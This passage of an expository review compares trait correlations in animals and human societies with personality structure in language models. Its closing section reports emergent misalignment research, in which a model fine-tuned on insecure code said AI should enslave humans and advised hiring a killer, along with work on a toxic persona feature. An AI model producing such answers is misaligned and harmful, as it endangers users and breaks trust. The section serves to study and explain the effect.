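Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of item i in the two samples. A value of 0.85 to 0.94 indicates fair similarity, and 0.95 or more means the factors are practically equal. Dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness all reached at least fair similarity in three further studies of chimpanzees, but neuroticism and openness did not. Weiss (2026), in *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, attributes the two failures to a shortage of suitable items and reports that adding more was partly successful.

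The table shows factors from several species. The crested macaque factors come from recorded behavior and experiments, the others from ratings.

| Animal | Factors |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism, openness |
| Orangutan | Dominance, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, intellect |
| Japanese macaque | Dominance, openness, friendliness, anxiety |
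| Crested macaque (wild males) | Aggressiveness, boldness, anxiety, sociability, connectedness |

*Personality of Wild Male Crested Macaques* reports that boldness and aggressiveness are separate factors. The males' response to unfamiliar sounds was not significantly related to either, and the correlations had opposite signs (−0.39 with aggressiveness and 0.32 with boldness). Behavioral tests on other animals give similar results, with aggression often separate from other traits.

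Researchers still dispute how closely ape factors match human ones. Michael Minkov argued in 2026 that the Big Five do not describe great apes well, because many items belong to different factors in apes and humans, and even in different chimpanzee studies. Weiss replied that primate researchers never claimed the factors were identical, and compared the shared names to "forelimb", which covers arms, wings and flippers. He also found that Minkov had left out relevant studies. For the item "bullying", Minkov reported no agreement across four chimpanzee studies, but Weiss counted agreement in four to six of seven.

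### Could the clusters come from the raters?

A more basic objection is that the clusters may reflect the raters' own beliefs about which traits go together, known as implicit personality theories. A keeper who thinks that curious animals are playful may give a curious orangutan a high score for playfulness without having seen it play much.

Weiss and colleagues (2012), in *All too human?*, tested this with ratings of chimpanzees and orangutans. When they removed differences between raters, including each rater's tendency to score particular items high or low, the original factors reappeared. When they instead removed differences between animals, they found a different set of factors. A third analysis, which estimated the factors from differences between animals while letting differences between raters vary freely, also gave factors similar to the original ones.

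Subtracting differences between raters cannot remove a belief that they all share. If every keeper assumes that a curious orangutan is also playful, they will all score it high on both traits, and the link will look like a property of the orangutan. The reverse analysis, which subtracts the animals' averages, is a better check. A keeper who overestimates an orangutan's curiosity should also overestimate its playfulness, so a shared belief should still link the two traits. That analysis produced different factors, which is evidence against shared beliefs as the main cause, though the raters' habits with particular words could have hidden such a link.

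Differences between species are further evidence against projection, because raters who projected human personality onto every ape should have produced the same factors each time. Orangutans have no conscientiousness factor, and bonobos and mountain gorillas have no neuroticism factor, although raters used similar questionnaires for all four species. When people rated other people on the ape questionnaire, ten items formed a conscientiousness factor, and seven of these also belong to the chimpanzee conscientiousness factor. The chimpanzee factor also includes "jealous", "irritable" and "defiant", which belong to other factors in humans.

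The dominance factor may partly reflect the wording of the questionnaire. *Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny* points out that the descriptions of items such as "dominant", "submissive" and "bullying" refer to competitive interactions, so these items might cluster because of how they are written. *Personality trait structures across three species of Macaca* adds that raters may bring stereotypes from their own cultures, but accepts that ratings can measure personality.

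### Comparing ratings with recorded behavior

The psychologist Jana Uher has argued that researchers should derive traits from what a species does, instead of starting with human adjectives. Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the great apes*, tried this with 20 zoo apes of four kinds. They recorded the apes' behavior and had them rated on both adjectives and specific behaviors. The three methods agreed substantially, but the behavior ratings predicted the apes' recorded behavior better than the adjective ratings did. For most traits, the behavior ratings accounted for most of the link between adjective ratings and recorded behavior. The result supports both sides, since the adjectives contained real information about the apes but were not the best way to get it.

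Supporters of ratings reply that the scores are as reliable as ratings of people. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* adds that they are heritable and predict later behavior in chimpanzees. For example, animals rated as more conscientious were less likely to drop out of a touchscreen task. Raters who share a stereotype will also agree, so reliability does not answer the objection about shared beliefs. Heritability is harder to explain this way, unless raters know which animals are related and expect them to be alike. But evidence that individual traits are real does not show that the correlations between them are real. Raters could judge curiosity and playfulness fairly accurately and still exaggerate the link between them.

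To test the correlations, researchers have to check whether recorded behavior forms the same clusters. It seems to in brown capuchin monkeys. Uher and Elisabetta Visalberghi found five factors in a behavior-based measure, and according to Weiss these were remarkably similar to the factors from ratings of a separate group of capuchins.

*Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations* (Katayama, Nakamichi and Yamada, 2026) reports a different result for 32 adult Japanese macaques in a park in Kyoto. Three researchers rated the animals, and a fourth watched each one for about 6.6 hours and recorded 20 kinds of behavior. The ratings formed three factors (dominance, anxiety and friendliness), and the behavior formed two (time spent with relatives and grooming of non-relatives). Neither behavioral factor predicted any rating factor, but monkeys with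 higher social rank scored higher on dominance and friendliness.

This evidence against ratings is weaker than it appears. The rate of aggression had a repeatability of zero between the two observation periods, so Katayama and colleagues dropped it, along with most of the other measures. They therefore had no behavioral factor to compare with dominance or anxiety. Only friendliness had a plausible counterpart, sociability toward relatives. The estimated relationship between the two was 0.07, but the interval ran from −0.38 to 0.53.

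The ratings separated boldness from aggression, so these raters did not simply assume that a fearless monkey is aggressive. "Fearful" and "timid" had strong negative loadings on dominance, whereas "aggressive" loaded mainly on the anxiety factor, along with "excitable" and "irritable". Only "bullying" loaded strongly on both factors.

### Is there one good-versus-bad dimension?

In many human samples, the Big Five traits correlate with one another. People who score higher on agreeableness also tend to score higher on conscientiousness and extraversion and lower on neuroticism. Some psychologists explain this with a general factor of personality, which runs from mostly desirable traits to mostly undesirable ones. Others attribute it to a halo effect, in which a rater with a good overall impression of someone rates that person favorably on every trait.

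Weiss, Adams and Johnson (2011), in *The Big None*, used several forms of factor analysis to look for a general factor in chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus macaques, and found no evidence of one in any of the three species. If one existed, a model with a single top-level factor should have fitted the data well, and the desirable traits should have loaded on it together.

The result also helps answer the objection about raters. Keepers have favorites, and a strong halo effect would have produced a general factor in the ratings even if the animals had none. The absence of a general factor suggests that keepers' overall approval of an animal did not dominate their scores, although they could still have had beliefs about particular pairs of traits.

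The broadest division in chimpanzee personality seems to mix good and bad traits. Neuroscience News' *Chimpanzees Show Similar Personality Traits to Humans* describes an analysis that first divided the ratings into two factors, Alpha and Beta. Alpha combined dominance with disinhibition (poor self-control), and Beta combined low dominance with positive emotion. The analysis then divided each factor into narrower traits.

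Some undesirable traits may still cluster. In 1999 Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues had people rate captive chimpanzees on traits resembling human psychopathy. High-scoring chimpanzees were more daring, teased others more and were less generous. This resembles the link between boldness and aggression, with a lack of generosity added. But the researchers chose the items to match a human disorder, so a reliable total score does not show that the traits form a natural cluster in chimpanzees.

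### The Tsimane of Bolivia

If raters' language and culture shape trait clusters, the clusters should differ in societies unlike those that produced the Big Five. One of the best-known tests involved the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013) surveyed 632 adults from 28 villages. These adults had an average of 1.2 years of schooling. A Tsimane assistant read them 43 items from a standard questionnaire, and they answered on a five-point scale illustrated with drawings.

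The answers did not form the usual five factors. The average congruence with an American sample was 0.62, far below the 0.90 that the researchers required for a good match. Only two factors were well defined. Prosociality combined sociability with kindness, trust and creativity, and industriousness combined energy, perseverance and thoroughness.

The case for exactly two dimensions is weaker than the case against five. Before the researchers adjusted the factors to make them easier to interpret, the first explained 20.8% of the variation in people's answers and the second only 5.2%, which looks more like a single dimension. The adjustment, varimax rotation, spreads the variation more evenly across the factors and keeps them uncorrelated, so it cannot show whether prosocial people also tend to be industrious. The ten correlations between the Big Five scores averaged 0.48 in absolute value,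 which suggests that prosocial people do tend to be industrious.

van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018), in *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, later found a general factor in the Tsimane, and stronger correlations between traits than in industrial countries. They interpret it as social effectiveness, partly because it was related to how engaged people seemed to the interviewer.

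The interview may have produced some of this factor. People who seemed shy to the interviewer scored lower on extraversion (correlation −0.58), but also on openness (−0.51), agreeableness (−0.50) and conscientiousness (−0.43). A shy person may give modest answers to every question asked face to face. When 430 Tsimane rated their husbands or wives instead, the first factor was less dominant, explaining 17.5% of the variation against 10.5% for the second. Shyness in the interview probably doesn't explain the whole factor, though, because van der Linden and colleagues found that people's own ratings and their spouses' ratings overlapped on it.

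### Translation and response style

Translation may also explain why the Big Five did not appear. Tsimane has no word for "art" or "enthusiasm", so the translators used phrases. "Generates enthusiasm" became something like "You really show to others whatever it is you want". They dropped an item about imagination because they found no phrase that people understood consistently. People may have taken "reserved" to mean modest, which would explain why it went together with "talkative".

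Response style could matter too. People who tend to agree with any statement will agree both that they are talkative and that they are quiet, which weakens the correlations within a trait. Gurven and colleagues measured this tendency using pairs of opposite items and found it about as strong as in Germans with little schooling. Correcting for it left the average congruence almost unchanged, at 0.60, but removing all 16 items worded in the opposite direction raised the average to 0.76. Difficulty with such items therefore seems to explain only part of the mismatch.

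The Big Five fitted no better among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish. The spouse ratings matched the American pattern slightly less well, at 0.56. However, even the most educated Tsimane lived and worked much like their neighbors, so the schooling comparison does not show what would happen if their way of life changed.

Results from Mongolia strengthen the objection about translation. In *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia*, Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) adapted a short questionnaire to the local culture and recovered the Big Five satisfactorily in a representative sample of 1,500 adults. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* calls personality structure a near universal, meaning it holds in most societies but not necessarily all. The Tsimane could be an exception, or a similarly adapted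 questionnaire might reveal more than two factors among them. Mongolia has cities and many occupations, so its results do not settle the question for small farming societies.

### Can social roles loosen trait correlations?

Smaldino, Lukaszewski and colleagues proposed in *Niche diversity can explain cross-cultural differences in personality structure* (2019) that traits are more tightly linked in societies with fewer social roles. If most people either farm or hunt, they are likely to develop one of a few combinations of traits. A city has roles for sociable salespeople, solitary programmers and people with many other combinations of traits.

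In their model, each simulated person starts with random values between 0 and 1 for a set of traits. Each role has its own ideal value for every trait, also chosen at random. People join the role that suits them best among those with room, and each trait then moves toward the role's ideal:

t′ = t + p(τ − t)

Here t is the person's original value, τ is the ideal value and p measures how far people adapt. At p = 0 they do not change, and at p = 1 they match the role perfectly.

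With two roles and p = 1, everyone has one of two personalities, so any two traits are perfectly correlated. With M equally large roles, the average squared correlation is 1/(M − 1), because the correlation depends only on how the random ideals happen to line up. It falls from 1 with two roles to 0.5 with three and about 0.01 with 100. When people adapt less, the correlations are weaker even with two roles. Factor analysis of the simulated traits yielded more factors when there were more roles.

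The model explains how tightly traits cluster but not which ones do. Because its ideals are random, boldness is as likely to go with peacefulness as with aggression. To explain why sociability goes with kindness among the Tsimane, the model would have to include information about which traits Tsimane roles actually reward.

Durkee, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Niche Diversity Predicts Personality Structure Across 115 Nations*, tested the idea on 685,089 people who took an English questionnaire online. They estimated the variety of roles in each country from its exports, the share of people living in cities, and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Countries with more varied roles had weaker links between the Big Five traits. One standard deviation more variety went with an average covariance 0.52 standard deviations lower. The relationship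 held after they controlled for agreement bias, English proficiency, mortality and other differences, and among the 42 countries where English is an official language.

The differences were small. The average covariance was 0.18, and it fell by only about 0.02 for each standard deviation of variety. Only people who could read English and use the internet took part, so the most traditional communities were probably missing. The measure of variety is also indirect. It correlated at 0.94 with the Human Development Index, so other effects of economic development, such as longer schooling, could explain the differences.

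One of the model's predictions also failed, that people differ more in each trait where there are more roles. Smaldino and colleagues had found this in 55 countries, but Durkee and colleagues found no clear effect in 115. Smaldino's team had used the earlier result to argue against a rival explanation, that societies have similar numbers of roles but differ in how strictly they make people conform, and the new result weakens that argument. However, Durkee's team also found slightly more personality dimensions in countries with more varied roles. The rival explanation does not easily explain this, because changing the pressure to conform in the simulations barely affected the number of factors.

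### Culture as a cause of trait structure

Chimpanzee ratings don't fit a simple version of the social-roles explanation. Chimpanzees have far fewer roles than any human society, so their traits should be tightly linked, yet their ratings form at least four factors and no general one. Tsimane adults, whose society has many more roles, produced only two clear factors. Chimpanzees may have more independent traits than the model predicts. But most of their raters came from industrial societies and may have drawn finer distinctions than a Tsimane rater would. Gurven and colleagues note that Tsimane often describe one another simply as good or bad across many areas of life. If Tsimane adults and zookeepers rated the same animals and obtained different factors, the difference would have to come from the raters.

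The evidence from human societies is therefore consistent with culture changing how people behave, by rewarding certain combinations of traits, or how they describe behavior, by giving them more or fewer words for it. Questionnaires cannot easily separate these effects, and the studies compared societies at one time instead of following them as their roles changed.

Neither effect requires genetic differences between societies. Gurven and colleagues suggest that people with the same genes may develop different combinations of traits depending on which are useful where they live, much as Bell and Sih's sticklebacks changed their behavior after living with trout.

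## Which traits go together in language models

A claim that two traits go together in language models can mean three things, depending on how researchers test it. They may compare many models and ask, for example, whether those that plan more also write more politely. They may tell one model to play many personas and correlate the personas' trait scores. Or they may strengthen one trait inside a single model and record which others change.

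| What researchers compare | What varies | Closest comparison in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | The model | Individuals in a population with many close relatives |
| Personas played by one model | The instruction | One keeper's ratings of many apes |
| One model at several strengths of one trait | The trait's strength | Juncos with and without testosterone implants |

Only a correlation across models resembles a behavioral syndrome. Each model has an average level of each trait, and researchers can run it many times to measure how repeatable that level is. A correlation across personas shows how one model links traits when it portrays characters. Strengthening a trait in a model, like giving an animal a hormone implant, can show that two traits respond to the same change, but not that they vary together without it.

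### A small population of relatives

Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text and often build several from the same pretrained model. Two such models may both be cautious and wordy because of their shared origin, so counting them as independent cases in a comparison across models exaggerates the evidence that caution and wordiness go together. Biologists studying wild animals seldom face this problem to the same degree.

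Suppose n models belong to equal families of m. Let ρ₁ be how strongly members of a family resemble one another in the first trait, and ρ₂ the same for the second. If the traits are in fact unrelated, the sample is worth only this many independent models:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

A sample of 80 models from 16 families of five gives as much information as 40 independent models if the resemblance within families is 0.5 in both traits, and as much as about 22 if it is 0.8. A study would need 198 independent models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the animal average.

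Running the same model repeatedly does not add individuals to a sample. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models from 17 developers a questionnaire about typical model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests. Each model answered every item 30 times, and Contreras weighted the answers so that each model counted once. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

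Contreras then repeated the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer each time. The factors mostly stayed the same, but the verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its congruence fell to 0.61, far below the 0.85 that counts as fair similarity.

"Boldness" in this questionnaire means giving original, confident and opinionated answers, which has little to do with a stickleback's behavior near a predator. Guardedness, which includes caution and refusing ambiguous requests, was almost unrelated to the other four factors, so models that described themselves as cautious did not describe themselves as less bold.

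### What agents do

Evidence for a syndrome has to come from behavior. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps using tools such as a command line. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analyzed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. Another language model labeled what the agent did at each step, and a program counted the kinds of words the agent used.

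The team adjusted the scores for the task and for the software that connected the model to its tools. Of 318 measures, they kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different enough between models. The last check used the same ratio as repeatability in animals, with a minimum of 0.10. Factor analysis gave two factors for actions and four for language:

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does |
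|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just observed before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader, using words such as "we" and "please" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never" and "always" |

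These are stable differences between models, but the clusters partly result from how the traits were measured. A model that plans often will score high on planning frequency, on how often planning accompanies other actions, and on how often it follows them. The razorfish scores overlapped in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also used varimax rotation, so their results, like those for the Tsimane, cannot show whether the factors are correlated, such as whether planful models tend to be deliberate.

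The planful and responsible traits come from separate analyses, so they can correlate. Newer models were more planful (correlation with release date 0.42) and less responsible (−0.68). If release date were the only link, the two traits would correlate at about −0.29. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards terse, planned execution over a conversational style. Two traits could therefore correlate across models because developers changed both in the same period.

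### Separating individuality from response bias

A model that tends to choose high numbers will score high on every trait where a higher number means more of that trait. If this tendency accounted for a fifth of the variation between models on each of two otherwise unrelated traits, the traits would correlate at 0.20, about the average correlation between animal behaviors.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated such biases from more specific differences. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, moral or masculine each word is. Each model gave every rating five times, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. They split each rating into parts:

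yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here yᵢⱼₖ is the rating that model j gives word i on occasion k, and μ is the overall average. τᵢ is the effect of word i shared by all models, and βⱼ is model j's general tendency to rate high or low. ιᵢⱼ is the effect specific to model j's ratings of word i, and εᵢⱼₖ is noise.

Agreement between models accounted for 32.1% of the variation on average, word-specific individuality for 16.9%, and general bias and noise for the rest. Individuality was lowest for pleasantness (4.8%) and highest for how masculine or feminine a word seems (34.0%).

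A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other 13 scales than from those of other models. This is strong evidence that the differences are more than a tendency to choose high or low numbers. But the pattern is across words within each model. Finding a syndrome would require correlating traits across models, and ten models are far too few. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the peculiarities predict what a model does outside the rating task.

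### Self-reports and behavior

Most research on personality in language models relies on questionnaires written for people. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model was told that some cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer after a user disagreed.

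Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction expected from human research, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on whether it gave in to the user.

The gap also appears with questionnaires written for language models, so unsuitable human questionnaires do not fully explain it. Contreras wrote items for language models and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. Self-reports and human ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly less guarded than average on its self-reports, but people rated it as much more guarded. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in agents. Self-reported extraversion correlated at 0.07 with the energetic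 factor, and the average strength of all the correlations between the Big Five and the six factors was 0.11. With 80 models, unrelated scores would give about 0.09.

Questions about a specific task predict a model's behavior better than broad personality questions do, at least within one conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, such as turning over cards carefully. When the task followed in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with behavior at 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. In people, too, broad traits seldom correlate above 0.20 with a specific behavior.

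In the same conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and may act consistently with them. When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the link between self-reports and behavior disappeared for giving in to others, though some links survived for honesty and implicit bias. These correlations are within-individual because they come from repeated runs of each model under varied settings, while the weak results from Contreras and Zhao's team are across models. Self-reports are therefore a poor guide to behavior at both levels, and a correlation between two self-reported traits is weak evidence that the matching behaviors go together.

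### Personas played by one model

Questionnaires are better suited to studying how a model portrays people. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) used one that covers six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They told three models to play personas with each trait set high, low or left unspecified. Because they set the traits independently, any strong correlation in the answers should come mainly from the model rather than the mix of personas.

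They then compared each model's table of trait correlations with tables from 500 people, 100 from each of five countries and regions. The matrix correlation, which measures how closely two tables agree (1 is a perfect match), was 0.432 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the closest model, and 0.558 between human samples. The share of correlations with the same sign in both tables was 0.691 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.719 between human samples.

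LLaMA-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, did not reproduce the human pattern of correlations between traits, with a matrix correlation of 0.056. It could follow the instructions, since its score for a trait rose when the researchers asked for more of it, but its other traits did not change as they would in people. Learning from human text is therefore not enough to give a model's personas the human pattern.

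The better models failed a stricter test, in which researchers set one trait high or low, measured how far the other five moved, and compared the changes with human data. When they set a trait low, the other traits moved in a partly human direction in all three models, with similarities of about 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they set it high, the similarity fell to about zero for LLaMA, −0.11 for DeepSeek and −0.29 for GPT-4o-mini. If the models had learned a single human-like set of correlations, the other traits should have moved as they do in humans in both cases. One possible reason is that fine-tuning has already made the models agreeable and conscientious, so asking for more of such a trait produces an exaggerated version of it.

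Personas also vary less across situations than people do. People's trait-related behavior varies mostly within each person, from one situation to another. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) found that models playing fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation. This high repeatability can make a raw correlation between two behaviors look stronger than it would in people, even if the among-individual correlation is the same.

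### Steering one trait and measuring the rest

Researchers can also change a trait without instructions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its internal activity. To make a steering vector, researchers record this activity while the model produces text that expresses a trait, and again while it produces text that expresses the opposite. They average each set and subtract one from the other. They then add the result to the activity as the model writes:

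h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activity, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α weakens the trait.

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the vectors for two traits have a cosine of 0.6, adding the first also moves the activity along the second by 0.6 of the first vector's length. The cosine thus resembles a genetic correlation in a breeding experiment.

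Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, made vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine similarity of 0.60, and those for "calm" and "dependable" had one of 0.75. The team attributes the first link to text in which anxious people are also inattentive or clumsy, and the second to a common cultural stereotype. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not examine or alter the training text.

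The effect on the model's writing was weaker than one would expect from the cosine. Steering toward "nervous" at strength 2 raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points on a 100-point scale, but raised carelessness by only 15.4. Steering toward "careless" at the same strength raised carelessness by 93.4 points, about six times as much.

In another test, the team held steering toward "outgoing" constant and varied steering toward "compassionate". Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, which they interpret as evidence that extraversion and agreeableness are independent. But agreeableness moved by only about 13 points in total, because the model already scored around 90. The test would have missed any link that appears only when agreeableness changes a lot.

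In a larger study, *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) looked for such links by steering one Big Five trait at a time and measuring all five in 13 models. Each model answered open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. They used ten steering strengths in each direction, from no steering to the strongest effect that left the writing fluent.

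The researchers compared the results with a common account of human personality, in which agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism go together, as do extraversion and openness. They checked four pairs of traits in each model. A pair counted as a match only if raising and lowering each trait both had the expected effect on the other.

| Pair of traits | Models that matched the human pattern, out of 13 |
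|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 10 |
| Agreeableness and low neuroticism | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | 4 |
| Conscientiousness and low neuroticism | 1 |

Overall, 46% of the cases matched, and no model matched on all four pairs. Chance alone would produce matches in 6% of cases if the four signs behind each match were independent, and in 50% if they always agreed, so 46% may not be better than chance. The differences between pairs are more informative. Agreeableness and conscientiousness matched in 10 of 13 cases, which suggests that the link between them is common in models, whereas the link between conscientiousness and low neuroticism almost never appeared in full.

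That last result conflicts with *PERSONA*, which reported a link between nervousness and carelessness. The conflict may arise partly because Feng and Zhao's team steered only nervousness and reported only its effect on carelessness, while Blas and colleagues required effects in both directions. Still, the link appeared in one experiment and failed a stricter test in 12 of 13 models, so it is not a general feature of language models.

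The study by Blas and colleagues also has limits. Its correlations show whether two traits changed together, but not by how much. A trait that rose by a hundredth of a point at each strength would count as much as one that rose sharply. They also scored the answers with classifiers trained on the same statements used to make the vectors, so two traits could seem linked because those statements used similar words. The answers all began with "I would", so they describe behavior and are closer to self-reports than the agents' records are.

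### Can developers separate the traits?

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the overlap between the vectors they used to steer a model's Big Five traits. The vectors for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, and the neuroticism vector pointed away from the other four. Making all five vectors perpendicular substantially weakened steering, so the researchers separated only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

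Bhandari and colleagues think that some traits share meanings the model needs to write coherently. We would also expect a loss from geometry alone, because removing the openness part from the extraversion vector leaves 1 − 0.68², or 54%, of its original effect along the extraversion direction. This is the same calculation as for the autonomy of boldness in the breeding example. A developer could compensate by steering harder, but only up to the point where the writing suffers.

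They also report that three dimensions explain more than 90% of the variation among the five vectors. This is weaker evidence of shared structure than it sounds, because three dimensions would explain 60% to 75% even if the vectors were all perpendicular and equally long.

Other methods give more independent traits. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes training the vectors one after another, which made them nearly perpendicular and allowed separate control of several traits. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also reports nearly perpendicular directions for the Big Five. These directions detected traits well, but their steering effect depended strongly on context.

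The cosines between trait vectors depend on the model and on how researchers construct the vectors. In *PERSONA*, "outgoing" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.64, which implies that extraversion goes with low conscientiousness. In Bhandari's vectors, extraversion and conscientiousness were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04. Biologists would not call a correlation a constraint if it vanished when they measured the traits differently.

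### How much of the structure comes from text

Human-like correlations between a language model's traits probably come partly from text, since a newly pretrained model has learned from little else, but fine-tuning seems to strengthen them. Han and colleagues compared six pretrained models with fine-tuned versions of the same models, testing whether Big Five scores predicted self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. In the pretrained models, conscientiousness and agreeableness predicted it, as they do in people, but neuroticism did not. After fine-tuning, all five traits predicted it, mostly in the same direction as in people.

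Fine-tuning may have created some of these links or revealed links that already existed. The pretrained models gave less consistent answers, and inconsistency weakens correlations, just as low repeatability does in animals. The comparison also includes only six models of each kind. It is good evidence that fine-tuning affects how human-like the structure looks, but not that the structure originates in fine-tuning.

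Fine-tuning could also explain some of the steering results. Before steering, the model in *PERSONA* scored 96 for calm and 94 for dependable, but 13 for nervous and 3 for careless. The vectors for nervous and careless may be similar partly because both lead away from the calm, dependable assistant that developers trained. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits in two models, fits this explanation. In one model, steering had its largest effects on traits such as exaggeration and rudeness, and almost no effect on respectfulness and dependability.

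Researchers could test the two explanations by computing the same vectors before and after fine-tuning. If the vectors for nervous and careless were already close in the pretrained model, fine-tuning could not be the cause. A stronger test would train one model on the full text and another on the same text without the passages in which anxious people are careless. None of these studies ran either test, so the explanation from training text remains an inference from which traits are linked.

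Even if text is the source, it contains people's beliefs about character as well as accurate descriptions of behavior. A model that links calm with dependable may have learned a fact about people or a stereotype, and its answers would look the same either way. Keepers who rate apes could make a similar mistake, but they have at least watched the animals. The best match with humans, DeepSeek's 0.432, is also between two sets of questionnaire answers. When researchers examined what agents did, they found six factors that were almost unrelated to the models' Big Five scores. There is therefore moderately good evidence that models inherit human ways of describing character, but little so far that they inherit the correlations in human behavior.

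## Training experiments that shift many traits at once

Fine-tuning a model on one behavior and then measuring others is closer to a breeding experiment than steering is, because fine-tuning changes the model itself, while steering changes it only while it generates text. The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations.

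### Training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help and their answers. Each answer was only code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

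The team then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated 20% of the answers misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans, and a user who was tired of their husband was advised to hire a killer. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

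These rates come from a few selected questions, and the team left out incoherent answers. The rates also depend on the format of the answers. When the team asked for answers formatted as Python code, all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected, gave more misaligned answers. Correlations between animal behaviors were likewise stronger when researchers tested both behaviors in the same place.

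As a control, the team trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code.

A further comparison suggests that bad behavior varies along more than one scale. The team fine-tuned some models to comply with harmful requests, and these models did comply, but they did not show the same misalignment when users asked harmless questions. The models trained on insecure code usually refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless ones.

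### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many directions, called features, that often have a recognizable meaning. Several "misaligned persona" features became more active in misaligned models. The team calls the most influential one the toxic persona feature.

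OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that in ordinary text this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. When the researchers added the feature to the original model's activity, the model gave misaligned answers, although some were incoherent. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but reduced it less in one trained on false legal information, so the feature is probably not the only cause.

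The team trained the autoencoder on the activity of the pretrained model underlying GPT-4o. The feature therefore existed before fine-tuning, as expected if models inherit such characters from text. But an autoencoder trained this way could easily miss a new feature that fine-tuning created.

The change was also easy to reverse. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned model's rate back to 0%.

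### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explains these results in terms of characters. To predict stories, speeches and online arguments, a model has to learn how different kinds of people behave. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which answers users. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who puts security flaws into code without mentioning them is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code shifts the Assistant toward malicious characters, who also do other bad things.

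Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how this could work:

odds after = odds before × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)

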